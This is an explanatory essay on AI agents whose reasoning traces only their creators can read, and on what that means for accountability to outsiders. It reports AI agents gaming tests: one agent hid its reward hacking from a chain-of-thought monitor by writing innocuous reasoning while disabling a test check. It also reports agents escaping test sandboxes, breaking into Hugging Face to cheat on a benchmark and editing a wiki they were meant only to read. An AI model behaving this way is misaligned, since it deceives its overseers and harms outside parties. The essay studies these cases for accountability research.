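# AI agents whose reasoning only their creator can inspect: confidentiality and accountability to outsiders

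## Who sees what when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, for example to run code or visit websites. Today's agents run on large language models, which generate text. Before acting, the model usually writes out its reasoning, such as what the task requires, what the last step found and which option to try next. This text is called the chain of thought or reasoning trace. For the leading commercial models, normally only the company that trained the model can read it in full. Customers see a summary or nothing, and the people and businesses affected by the agent's actions see none of it.

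Letting only the company inspect an agent's reasoning matters most when someone else wants the agent's actions explained. The company can read the reasoning and report what it found, and everyone else has to decide whether to believe the report. Without full publication, how good outsiders' grounds are for believing it depends first on which parts of the record each party holds.

The creator is the company that trains the model and controls its full records. A deployer is a business that builds a service on the creator's model, usually without seeing the full reasoning, and the user is the person who gives that service a task. An affected outsider is a person or organisation the agent acts upon that has no contract with the creator, such as the owner of a website the agent visits. Regulators may take an interest in any of these parties. There are few creators: *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer,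 Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

### One booking, from request to confirmation

Suppose a housing association uses a creator's model to build a maintenance assistant for its tenants. A tenant writes that the boiler keeps cutting out and asks for an engineer. The association's software sends that message to the creator's servers, along with the association's standing instructions (use a local heating firm, take the earliest appointment, stay under a price limit) and a list of the tools the model may use.

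The model begins with a chain of thought. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes Claude at this stage as restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping the paths that fail. The model then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs, here the address of a heating firm's website. The association's software, not the model, carries out the call and sends the text of the page back to the creator's servers in a new request. The model continues with more reasoning and another call.

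The heating firm keeps its same-day appointments for homes without heating, and its booking form has a box to tick if the customer has none. The agent ticks it. The site confirms the booking, and the tenant gets a message that an engineer will come at two o'clock. The engineer arrives to find the radiators warm, while a family whose heating has failed is waiting until the next day. The firm wants to know why the agent ticked the box.

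The transcript is the complete record of such a run, with instructions, chain of thought, tool calls and results in order. The table shows who can see each part by default when the model is closed, meaning its creator does not release its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output).

| Part of the record | Creator | Deployer | User | Affected outsider | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
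| Instructions | Yes | Yes, and writes most of them | Only the user's own request | No | No |
| Chain of thought | Yes | No; at most an encrypted copy | No | No | No |
| Tool calls | Yes | Yes | If the deployer's interface shows them | Only the requests that reach its own site | No |
| Results | Yes, as text returned to the model | Yes | If the deployer's interface shows them | Only its own site's replies | No |
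| Summary of the reasoning | Yes | If it switches summaries on | If the deployer passes them on | No | No |
| Final answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The creator can see tool calls and results because they pass through its servers, but it sees only their text. For example, it could not tell from the transcript that the radiators were warm. Whether the creator also stores the text depends on the deployer's contract and settings.

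What the user sees depends on the deployer and varies widely. Of the 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues counted ten that offered detailed action traces with visible reasoning and six that showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. The researchers worked from public documents and demonstrations, and the big three creators return summaries at best, so some of the reasoning counted as visible was probably summary text.

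The outsider may not know there is a transcript to ask about. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI, so the heating firm could easily assume the tenant made the booking personally.

In a creator-only audit, only the creator can read the transcripts, and the creator decides what others learn from them. The creator may examine stored records after the agent has acted (a post-hoc audit) or look at the reasoning and actions during the run, early enough to stop it (live inspection). In the boiler case, the housing association holds every part of the record except the reasoning, so it can tell the firm exactly what the agent entered in the form and when, but not why.

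### How a commercial interface withholds the trace

A model produces its reasoning and its answer as one stream of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Markers in the stream label the parts. In gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published, the reasoning belongs to a channel named "analysis" and the reply to one named "final", according to the company's guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Software called a parser detects the marker and sends the text after it to a separate stream, according to *what is reasoning*, a blog post of August 2026. The creator can then deliver the answer and withhold the reasoning.

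What the deployer receives in place of the reasoning differs a little from company to company:

- Anthropic has a second model write a summary, which the first model never receives. As of November 2026, developers can ask for this summary, but on every model newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the default is an empty field. No display setting returns the raw text.
- In OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, as the guide stood in June 2026, the company states that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens. A summary comes only if the developer requests one, and for the latest models the developer may first have to verify its organisation with OpenAI.
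- Google also returns only the final output unless the developer turns summaries on, and even then, as the company warns in Google's *Gemini thinking*, the summary may be empty, for instance when the model did little reasoning.

Some agents display a running commentary that is easy to mistake for their reasoning. Several recent Claude models can write notes between tool calls about what they have just found and what they will do next. Anthropic explains that the model writes these notes for the person watching. The screen shows a summary of each note. If a developer has switched on ordinary summaries of the reasoning, both arrive in the same form and the developer cannot tell them apart.

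The original trace still has to be stored somewhere, because the model keeps no memory between requests. When the text of the booking page comes back, the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue from where it stopped. One solution is for the creator to store the trace. Goedecke describes OpenAI's version in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces*. The deployer sends an identifier for the conversation, and OpenAI's server inserts the stored reasoning before the model runs, then removes it before sending the reply. Google offers a similar mode.

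Alternatively, the creator can encrypt the full reasoning and attach it to the reply as a block of apparently random characters that the deployer cannot read. The deployer's software stores the block and sends it back unchanged with the next request, and the creator's server decrypts it and rebuilds the conversation. Anthropic calls the block a signature, and Google calls it a thought signature. OpenAI calls it an encrypted reasoning item and provides it for deployers who do not let the company store their conversations. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), this design prevents competitors from harvesting the reasoning and customers from tampering with it, and saves the creator the cost of storage. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that he looked for the reasoning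 in the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer, and found a signature of 600 characters and no text.

When an agent's reasoning is stored in encrypted blocks, whoever holds the record may be unable to read it. A deployer that has opted out of storage may have the only lasting copy of its agent's reasoning, while the creator has the key. If the housing association clears its logs after a month, it may destroy the only evidence with which anyone could answer the heating firm, without ever having been able to read it. The encryption has also proved fallible, since Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from the interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

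The deployer does learn roughly how much reasoning there was. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens, and all three companies charge for them, so customers pay for text they cannot check. In a sample response in OpenAI's guide, reasoning accounts for 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* that the hidden share often exceeded 90 per cent.

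These practices are recent, and older descriptions of them are misleading. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024. Anthropic initially showed its model's reasoning. According to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy. Goedecke's description of Claude as the exception among the large Western creators is therefore out of date.

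With an open-weight model, the creator publishes the weights, so the deployer can run the model on its own machines and read the raw trace. If the housing association had used such a model, it could have read the lines just before the tick, but the tenant and the heating firm would have been no better off. OpenAI advises deployers of its gpt-oss models not to show the raw trace to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the deployer's instructions. It recommends showing them a summary that another model has screened. A few creators have disclosed more. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed all users the full reasoning of its R1 model, a feature that became hugely popular according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay on these disclosure policies in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum.

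### What a summary cannot show

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, sort the material that a reader might have into four tiers, starting closest to the action: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed version such as the creator's summary, and the explanation that an interface presents to the user. Each step can lose information or introduce errors. A summariser, they argue, may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may add coherence that the original lacked or claims that it does not support.

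Two different traces could lie behind the tick in the booking form. In one, the model takes "keeps cutting out" to mean that the home has no heating. In the other, the model notes that the heating works some of the time, that the form reserves the early slots for homes without any, and that its instructions call for the earliest appointment, so it answers yes to get it. The first is a misreading, but the second is a false statement made to obtain a benefit, and a firm that learned of it might well block the assistant. A summary such as "completing the form to secure the earliest appointment" would fit both traces.

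Nobody outside the companies knows how often real summaries blur a difference of this kind. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on raw traces and internal activations and left the step from trace to summary for future work, so they have argued for their account of what summarising does but not measured it. Anthropic tells developers that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. That may be true, but Asimov's Addendum points out that no tool exists for assessing how faithful a summary is to the full trace, and a deployer who has only the summary cannot compare the two.

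So the housing association is in an awkward position when the firm, the tenant or an authority demands an explanation. It could ask the model, but the reply would be new text written for a reader, the tier furthest from the computation, and Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse to reproduce their reasoning in the answer. Sun and colleagues note that the same prompt can lead to different reasoning from one run to the next, so running the task again would show only what the model might do with such a request. That would help prevent a repeat but would not establish what happened the first time. The association's remaining option is to ask the creator, and its explanation then depends on what the creator agrees to look up and pass on.

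Often another business sits between the model's developer and the company using the agent. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, is a platform that runs on OpenAI's models and lets companies set up their own agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues observe that neither the platform nor the company using it can fully see what the other contributes, and that the company cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. A complaint about such an agent may have to pass through both the company and the platform before it reaches a business that can answer it.

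When OpenAI introduced o1, the programmer Willison objected in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he could run a complex prompt and have key details of its evaluation hidden from him, which he called "a big step backwards". Asimov's Addendum proposes graduated access as a remedy. Businesses that use AI in critical applications would see full traces, and regulators of high-risk systems could audit their decision processes.

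### Secrecy and inscrutability

Full access to the trace would remove one kind of opacity and leave another in place. The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew the distinction in 2016, in an article on machine-learning algorithms. Some opacity is deliberate, because a company keeps its methods to itself. Some comes from the way these systems compute, at a scale and in a form that people cannot follow even with everything in front of them. (She named a third source as well, the specialised training that it takes to read code.)

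The empty field, the summary and the encrypted block are forms of deliberate secrecy, which the creator could reverse, as OpenAI in effect did for gpt-oss. Nobody chose inscrutability, and it affects the creator too. The creator can read the whole trace, but it may omit or misdescribe what led to the action. Investigating further requires tools that analyse the model's internal activations. Nobody without the weights can use these tools, and so far they give partial answers.

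Readers may misjudge a reasoning trace even when it is faithful. Li and colleagues had three open-weight models analyse computer code for security flaws, then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses. Each juror had the code, the full reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer, so nothing relevant was kept secret. On the smallest model's analyses, the jury's grade was right 42 per cent of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have been right 53 per cent of the time. Across all three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, all three jurors accepted an analysis in which certain characters in a text would make a program write past the end of its memory. Human reviewers rejected it because every function involved stops at the first such character, so the overflow cannot occur.

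The samples are small, at most 59 analyses per model, and the jury represented only one type of reader. Two people who graded the smallest model's analyses agreed with each other moderately well, and much better than the jury agreed with either of them. A reader with the right expertise may therefore benefit much more from access to the full trace than the jury's score suggests.

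## Why creators keep the reasoning to themselves

When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it explained why customers would not see the model's chain of thought. It wanted to monitor the reasoning, for example to check whether the model was manipulating a user, and thought this would work only if it did not train the reasoning to comply with policies or please users. It did not want to show users reasoning that had not been trained in these ways. It also mentioned competitive advantage, and Willison, who quoted the explanation in his notes on the launch, took this to mean that other companies might train their models on reasoning OpenAI had paid to develop.

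Creators have since also cited privacy and security. Most of these are good reasons to withhold the trace from some people. A rival, a user, a heating firm with a complaint and an inspector who has signed a secrecy agreement would use it very differently, so a good reason to withhold it from the rival may not apply to the inspector.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The distiller sends the stronger model many tasks, stores the replies and trains its own model to produce the same text when given the same task. Creators routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. If the replies include the chain of thought, the training text contains the steps that led to each answer, including false starts and checks, as well as the answer itself. Anthropic considers transcripts of Claude's reasoning the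 most valuable data a distiller can get, according to an October 2026 post quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

Google's Gemini displayed its reasoning at first, but Google soon began to hide it. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, gives fear of distillation as a likely reason.

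In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

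In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories in China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for five of them. These figures cover different periods, so the last column of the table divides each total by the number of days.

| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
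|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two totals cannot be added.

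Outsiders cannot check these figures because Anthropic has not published in full the internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data it used to identify the laboratories. A joint warning from US security agencies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), supports the general accusation, names six firms and lists the extraction of chains of thought among their tactics. But it is careless in places. It dates DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek copied from. EconoTimes reports that China's commerce ministry called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". The number of exchanges also does not measure how much a laboratory gained from them.

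Anthropic also cites public safety, saying that a copied model is unlikely to retain the safeguards that stop the original from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If so, the public has an interest in the secrecy, as Anthropic's shareholders do.

Hiding the reasoning makes copying harder but does not prevent it. Anthropic tells developers that it encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation, but that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print it by editing the earlier part of the conversation. After closing off such routes, the company announced in October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* cautions that the claim rests on internal evaluations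 and that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold. The safeguards also affect honest customers. Several developers had to rework their software, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain requests that its filters block, even if the filter was wrong.

Distillers pose as customers, so a creator that wants to keep the reasoning trace from them has to keep it from customers in general. Anthropic notes that a single prompt from a distillation campaign can look harmless, and that the pattern becomes clear only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. The risk of distillation is therefore a legitimate reason not to attach the trace to every reply.

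The risk that a rival could train a model on the agent's reasoning is a poor reason to refuse the heating firm, which wants a few lines from one run. Releasing one trace for every well-founded complaint would give away very little training data, and a rival that filed complaints to collect traces would get them slowly and be easy to notice. An inspector who reads transcripts at the creator's office and leaves without copies takes away no training data.

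NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the stolen text is worth less. A wrongly suspected customer would also get altered text and have no way of noticing. This strengthens the case for inspection, because someone other than the creator would need to check how often it happens.

### Keeping the trace useful for monitoring

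OpenAI bases its argument about monitoring on the observation that reasoning models often state their bad intentions outright. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) describes a model that wrote "Let's hack" before it subverted a task. OpenAI's researchers wanted to know what happens if a creator trains a model not to write such things.

The researchers were training a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. They gave it partly finished software and told it to make the code pass all the unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works. A model can pass without doing the work, for example by changing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. A second model, GPT-4o, monitored the agent. It caught far more cheating when it had access to the agent's reasoning as well as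 its actions than a monitor with access to only the actions.

The researchers then used the monitor in training. Each time it flagged the agent's reasoning, the agent received a lower reward. The agent cheated less than one trained without the penalty and completed more tasks properly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

In one example, the agent trained without the penalty wrote that it could define a function to skip all the tests, and then did so. In another, the penalised agent wrote what reads like ordinary debugging, discussing at length why a counter might be going wrong and saying it would implement a fix. It then replaced the check in the test with a command that does nothing.

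OpenAI concluded that creators should not put strong pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models until they understand the effects better. It acknowledged that light pressure could be beneficial, but said a company would find it hard to tell when its model had begun to hide its intent.

In this part of the study, the monitor saw only the penalised agent's reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agent could cheat in this way only because of that limit. Anyone who looked at the edited test would have noticed that the check was gone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pressure can make a trace misleading, but weaker evidence that an inspector with the whole transcript would miss the cheating. Later measurements, including those in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, give some further reassurance.

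The argument for secrecy combines this result with a prediction about customers. If they could read the trace, they would come across rude, alarming or embarrassing passages and complain, and the creator would be tempted to train the model to write more acceptable ones.

One objection is that a company can show people the reasoning trace without training the model on their reactions to it.

That is correct, but keeping the two apart may be difficult. Creators use customers' ratings of answers in training, and if the reasoning appears next to the answer, a rating will partly reflect the reasoning, even if nobody intends it to. Traces that users post online may also end up in the training data of later models. And if screenshots of a model's ugliest reasoning circulate every week, the company may eventually abandon its rule, and outsiders might not find out.

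Keeping the reasoning secret does not remove this last difficulty, however. In OpenAI's experiment, the pressure came from the company's own monitor, not from customers. A creator that hides the trace can still train on it, and outsiders are even less likely to find out. A rule about training protects the trace, and an inspector with access to the creator's records could check whether the company follows it.

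The argument supports keeping raw traces from the many users whose reactions are used in training. OpenAI suggests giving these users a summary or a cleaned-up version written by a separate model. The argument does not justify withholding raw traces from the heating firm, which provides no ratings, or from an inspector, provided the creator does not respond to an unfavourable report by penalising the quoted passages in training. OpenAI seems to agree, since it describes the raw reasoning of gpt-oss as meant for analysis and safety research by those who run the model.

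### Other people's secrets

A trace may contain information that neither the creator nor the reader has a right to share. It may also contain the harmful content that OpenAI warns of, since a model may work out part of the answer to a dangerous request before refusing it. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which open models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote harmful content in their reasoning even when the final answer was safe.

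The researchers studied private data. They created 20 fictional people with 26 pieces of personal information each, such as age and health conditions, and placed the models in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment. In each of the 4,160 combinations, the model had to decide whether to share the item. The researchers told the models to write placeholders instead of real values in their reasoning.

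The models almost completely ignored the instruction to use placeholders for personal data. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1 per cent of traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5 per cent. Real personal data appeared in 19 to 78 per cent of traces, depending on the model. When the researchers made three of the models reason at greater length, from 175 tokens to 1,050, the final answers revealed less private data, but the share of traces containing it rose by about 12 percentage points. Reasoning also appeared in the answers. In one case DeepSeek-R1 declined to give a user's age, then started reasoning again in the visible reply and stated that the user was 41.

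The data in that study belonged to the agent's own user. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested what happens to other people's records. He set up fictional services, such as a hospital's patient portal, gave the model three records, one of which belonged to the logged-in user, and told it never to reveal the other two. The user then tried to obtain those two with short, ordinary questions. Across the four model families that can reason, 3 to 49 per cent of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Also telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

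Both studies used invented people and open-weight models, whose traces anyone can read. Large closed models may behave better or worse. But personal data seems to appear in traces so readily that a creator would be reckless to publish them unscreened.

A model can also reveal private information when its trace is hidden. When Otroshi Shahreza's questioner asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, one of the models, Qwen3 32B, refused to answer for 75 per cent of the people who had one and 25 per cent of those who did not. The model had looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning, and its refusal revealed it. Redaction is harder for the same reason, because software that deletes names and numbers from a trace would not catch a sentence that lets a reader infer the same fact. Somebody therefore has to read the text before an outsider sees it.

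These secrets often belong to people who cannot see the trace. The housing association wrote the instructions and the price limit that its agent's reasoning might reveal, so it could hardly object to reading them, yet on a closed model the creator withholds the trace from the association too. Likewise, the tenant's address is no reason to hide the trace from the tenant. Another tenant's medical details would be a good reason to hide that passage from both the tenant and the heating firm, but not to withhold the lines about the tick in the booking form. Nor would those details justify keeping out an inspector with a duty of confidentiality, who could read them without publishing them, as accountants and hospital auditors do with private records.

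### Bargaining with an open mind

Secrecy can also protect the person an agent negotiates for. Suppose the housing association sends its agent to buy a replacement pump and allows it to pay up to £100. The seller would accept £60 or more. Any price in between benefits both sides and divides a £40 surplus between them. At £80, each gains £20.

If the seller can read the agent's reasoning, it finds the limit of £100, asks for £100 and refuses to go lower. The agent's instructions permit the purchase, so the seller gets the whole £40.

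If the seller cannot read the reasoning, it has to guess the buyer's limit. Suppose it considers every limit between £60 and £120 equally likely and makes a single offer at a price p. The buyer accepts with probability (120 − p)/60, and a sale earns the seller p − 60. The seller's expected gain, (p − 60)(120 − p)/60, is greatest at p = 90. The association buys the pump for £90 and keeps £10 of the surplus only because its limit is secret.

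Secrecy also prevents some deals. If its limit were £80, the association would turn down the £90 offer, even though a sale at £70 would have suited both sides. A seller who could read the limit would have asked for £80 and sold the pump. Reading the trace leads to more sales in this example, but the seller gets all the gains.

A result from game theory suggests the opposite. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who each submit a computer program to choose their move. Each program receives the text of the other before moving. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Players who meet once and cannot read each other's programs will both defect, because defecting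 earns more points whatever the other does.

Suppose both players submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect." The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can sustain a wide range of outcomes, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

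The method works for the pump. Each side submits a program that trades at £80 if the other side has submitted the matching program, and otherwise makes no deal. Both gain £20, and neither can do better by submitting something else. The association's program need not include its limit of £100. But programs that trade only at £65 or only at £95 would be just as stable, so reading each other's programs helps the two sides agree but doesn't make the price fair.

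In the bargaining example, only the seller can read the other side's reasoning, and it learns a private limit that commits the buyer to nothing, whereas in Tennenholtz's game both sides can read each other's programs, and the text determines what each program will do. A chain of thought doesn't guarantee what an agent will do, because the model writes it for one occasion, it may leave out what matters, and the next action may not follow from it. Publishing traces would therefore expose people's limits without letting their agents cooperate as Tennenholtz described. For that, the agents would need commitments that the other side could verify, and these could be public while the reasoning stayed private.

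The seller should not see the agent's trace during the negotiation. The argument for secrecy weakens afterwards, although the association may want to buy another pump next year and would still prefer to black out the figure. There is no reason to keep the association from reading its own agent's trace, and the argument does not apply to an inspector, who is not bargaining for the pump.

Keeping an agent's reasoning private also protects less than it seems to, because the agent may reveal confidential information in conversation. *Loose Lips* (2026) tested agents that held private information while conversing with other agents, and found that models that completed more of their task also leaked more. Among the Qwen models, versions that reason before responding mostly leaked more than those that do not, though at the smallest size both were among the worst leakers.

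Sharing traces can also create a security risk. If someone plants hidden instructions on a web page to hijack visiting agents, a trace might show them which wording nearly worked and which warnings the deployer had given the agent. That is a reason not to give raw traces automatically to every website an agent visits, including the heating firm's. Someone who has read the trace could still give the firm an explanation.

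### Inspectors in other secretive industries

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI then let three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research study the agents' logs. According to The Indian Express, the researchers could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent a total of six days, and could investigate only one week of the two-month incident.

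Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, thinks AI companies should accept outside access to their systems, as other industries long have. The makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property, she argues, but outsiders still get access to those systems. "I think that it can be done for AI providers," she said.

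Her comparison with reactor designs counters the claim that valuable secrets are reason enough to refuse inspection. Creators defend the secrecy of their models' reasoning by saying that it is commercially valuable and dangerous in the wrong hands, and the same is true of a reactor design.

The companies' remaining worry is that evaluators could pass secrets to rivals. The comparison with reactors is less reassuring here. Few people can evaluate the most capable models, so the same organisation may assess several competing creators in turn, and its staff may later work for one of them. A competitor that learned a reactor's design would still need years to build it, but a training method or monitoring technique might be explained in one conversation and be in use within weeks.

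These are reasons to choose evaluators carefully and bind them by contract, and they apply to some records much more than to others. An evaluator who spends months inside a company may learn how it trains its models, but one who looks up why an agent ticked a box on a heating firm's website would learn little that a rival could use.

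## What affected outsiders can find out on their own

The heating firm can start looking into its wasted appointment without anyone's permission. Like any outsider in its position, it needs to find out what happened, whose agent it was, why the agent acted as it did, and what else the agent affected.

The firm's web server logs the time, page and network address of each request, along with the user agent, a short text that names the visiting software. From the log and the completed form, the firm can establish that somebody ticked the box and took the two o'clock slot. But the address belongs to whoever runs the software that carries out the tool calls, which is either the housing association or the cloud company whose servers it rents. Nothing in the log leads to the model's creator. The user agent doesn't reliably identify the software either, because a programmer can put any name there.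 In 2025 TollBit, which helps websites charge AI bots for access and so has a commercial interest in the problem, reported that AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet give their name as Chrome and look just like human visitors in site logs.

The OpenAI agents that got around their restrictions in 2026 left much more detailed evidence than a booking form does, and skilled investigators spent weeks studying it. A heating firm is very unlikely to establish what those investigators could not.

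### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs software that automatically processes the datasets people upload. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to make that software run commands, collected passwords and access keys, and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. The company's alarm system, in which a language model sorts security alerts, connected weak signals and flagged the break-in. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen keys and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

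Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows what the victim had found out without the creator's help. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and could describe in some detail what the intruder had done. It could also tell that the intruder was an autonomous agent system, because thousands of actions had come from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists further signs, including parallel actions, needless repetition and invented log entries. Such signs distinguish a machine from a person but don't identify which company's model is involved. Hugging Face did not know whose model it was, or even whether it was commercial or open-weight, and suggested no motive for the intrusion.

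Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because it contained many real attack commands. The company then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Few affected outsiders have the staff or computers to do the same.

Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on 11 July. Most of the actions led nowhere. The agent had first broken out of an OpenAI test environment and taken over another company's publicly accessible coding environment, which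 it used as a base. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, identifies that company as a customer of the cloud platform Modal, so at least one other outsider was affected.

The reconstruction is so good because Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's own logs from the base while fighting the intrusion, then matched them with the company's server records. Without those logs, the company would have known much less about what the agent did before it arrived and between its visits. The company concluded that the only customer content the agent reached was a set of test solutions in five datasets.

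Those solutions also suggested a motive. The agent was taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Hugging Face infers that the agent guessed the solutions might be on its platform and broke in to cheat. The inference is sensible, but the company published it only after OpenAI had said which test its models were taking. Researchers at METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, so they could look for the motive directly. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked. An agent with either aim might well have looked for the solutions.

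OpenAI had all the transcripts but was slow to recognise its own agents. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it concluded only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. That was eleven days after the first action in Hugging Face's timeline and four days after Hugging Face had gone public. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. OpenAI had also missed several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During those eleven days, Hugging Face did not know whom to ask, and OpenAI could not have given it a useful answer.

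Even this investigation did not find every trace. In *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, a security firm describes how it recovered 510 files that the agent had stored in two public repositories on Hugging Face itself. The files cover less than nine hours of the campaign. In September, a group of researchers found a much larger collection on a public link-shortening service, where the agents had stored pieces of code inside web links. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how they decoded more than 80,000 of the agents' scripts. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this list of links, which had been public for over two months and contained some of its access keys. It had revoked the keys in July, and it said that the scripts duplicated ones it already had. The find therefore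 supports Hugging Face's reconstruction, but it also shows that a victim's secrets can be in public places that the victim has not thought to check.

### Working out whose agents they were

By the time of the Hugging Face break-in, other OpenAI agents had spent weeks on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. OpenAI had given them timed tasks that involved finding facts on the web, in an environment meant to let them read websites but not edit them. They found a way to edit the wiki anyway and used it to share answers. When a moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups and directed one another to new locations. According to Reuters, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd discovered more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity.

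The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German Wiki* describes the evidence linking the agents to OpenAI. About half the agents used names suggesting the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards.

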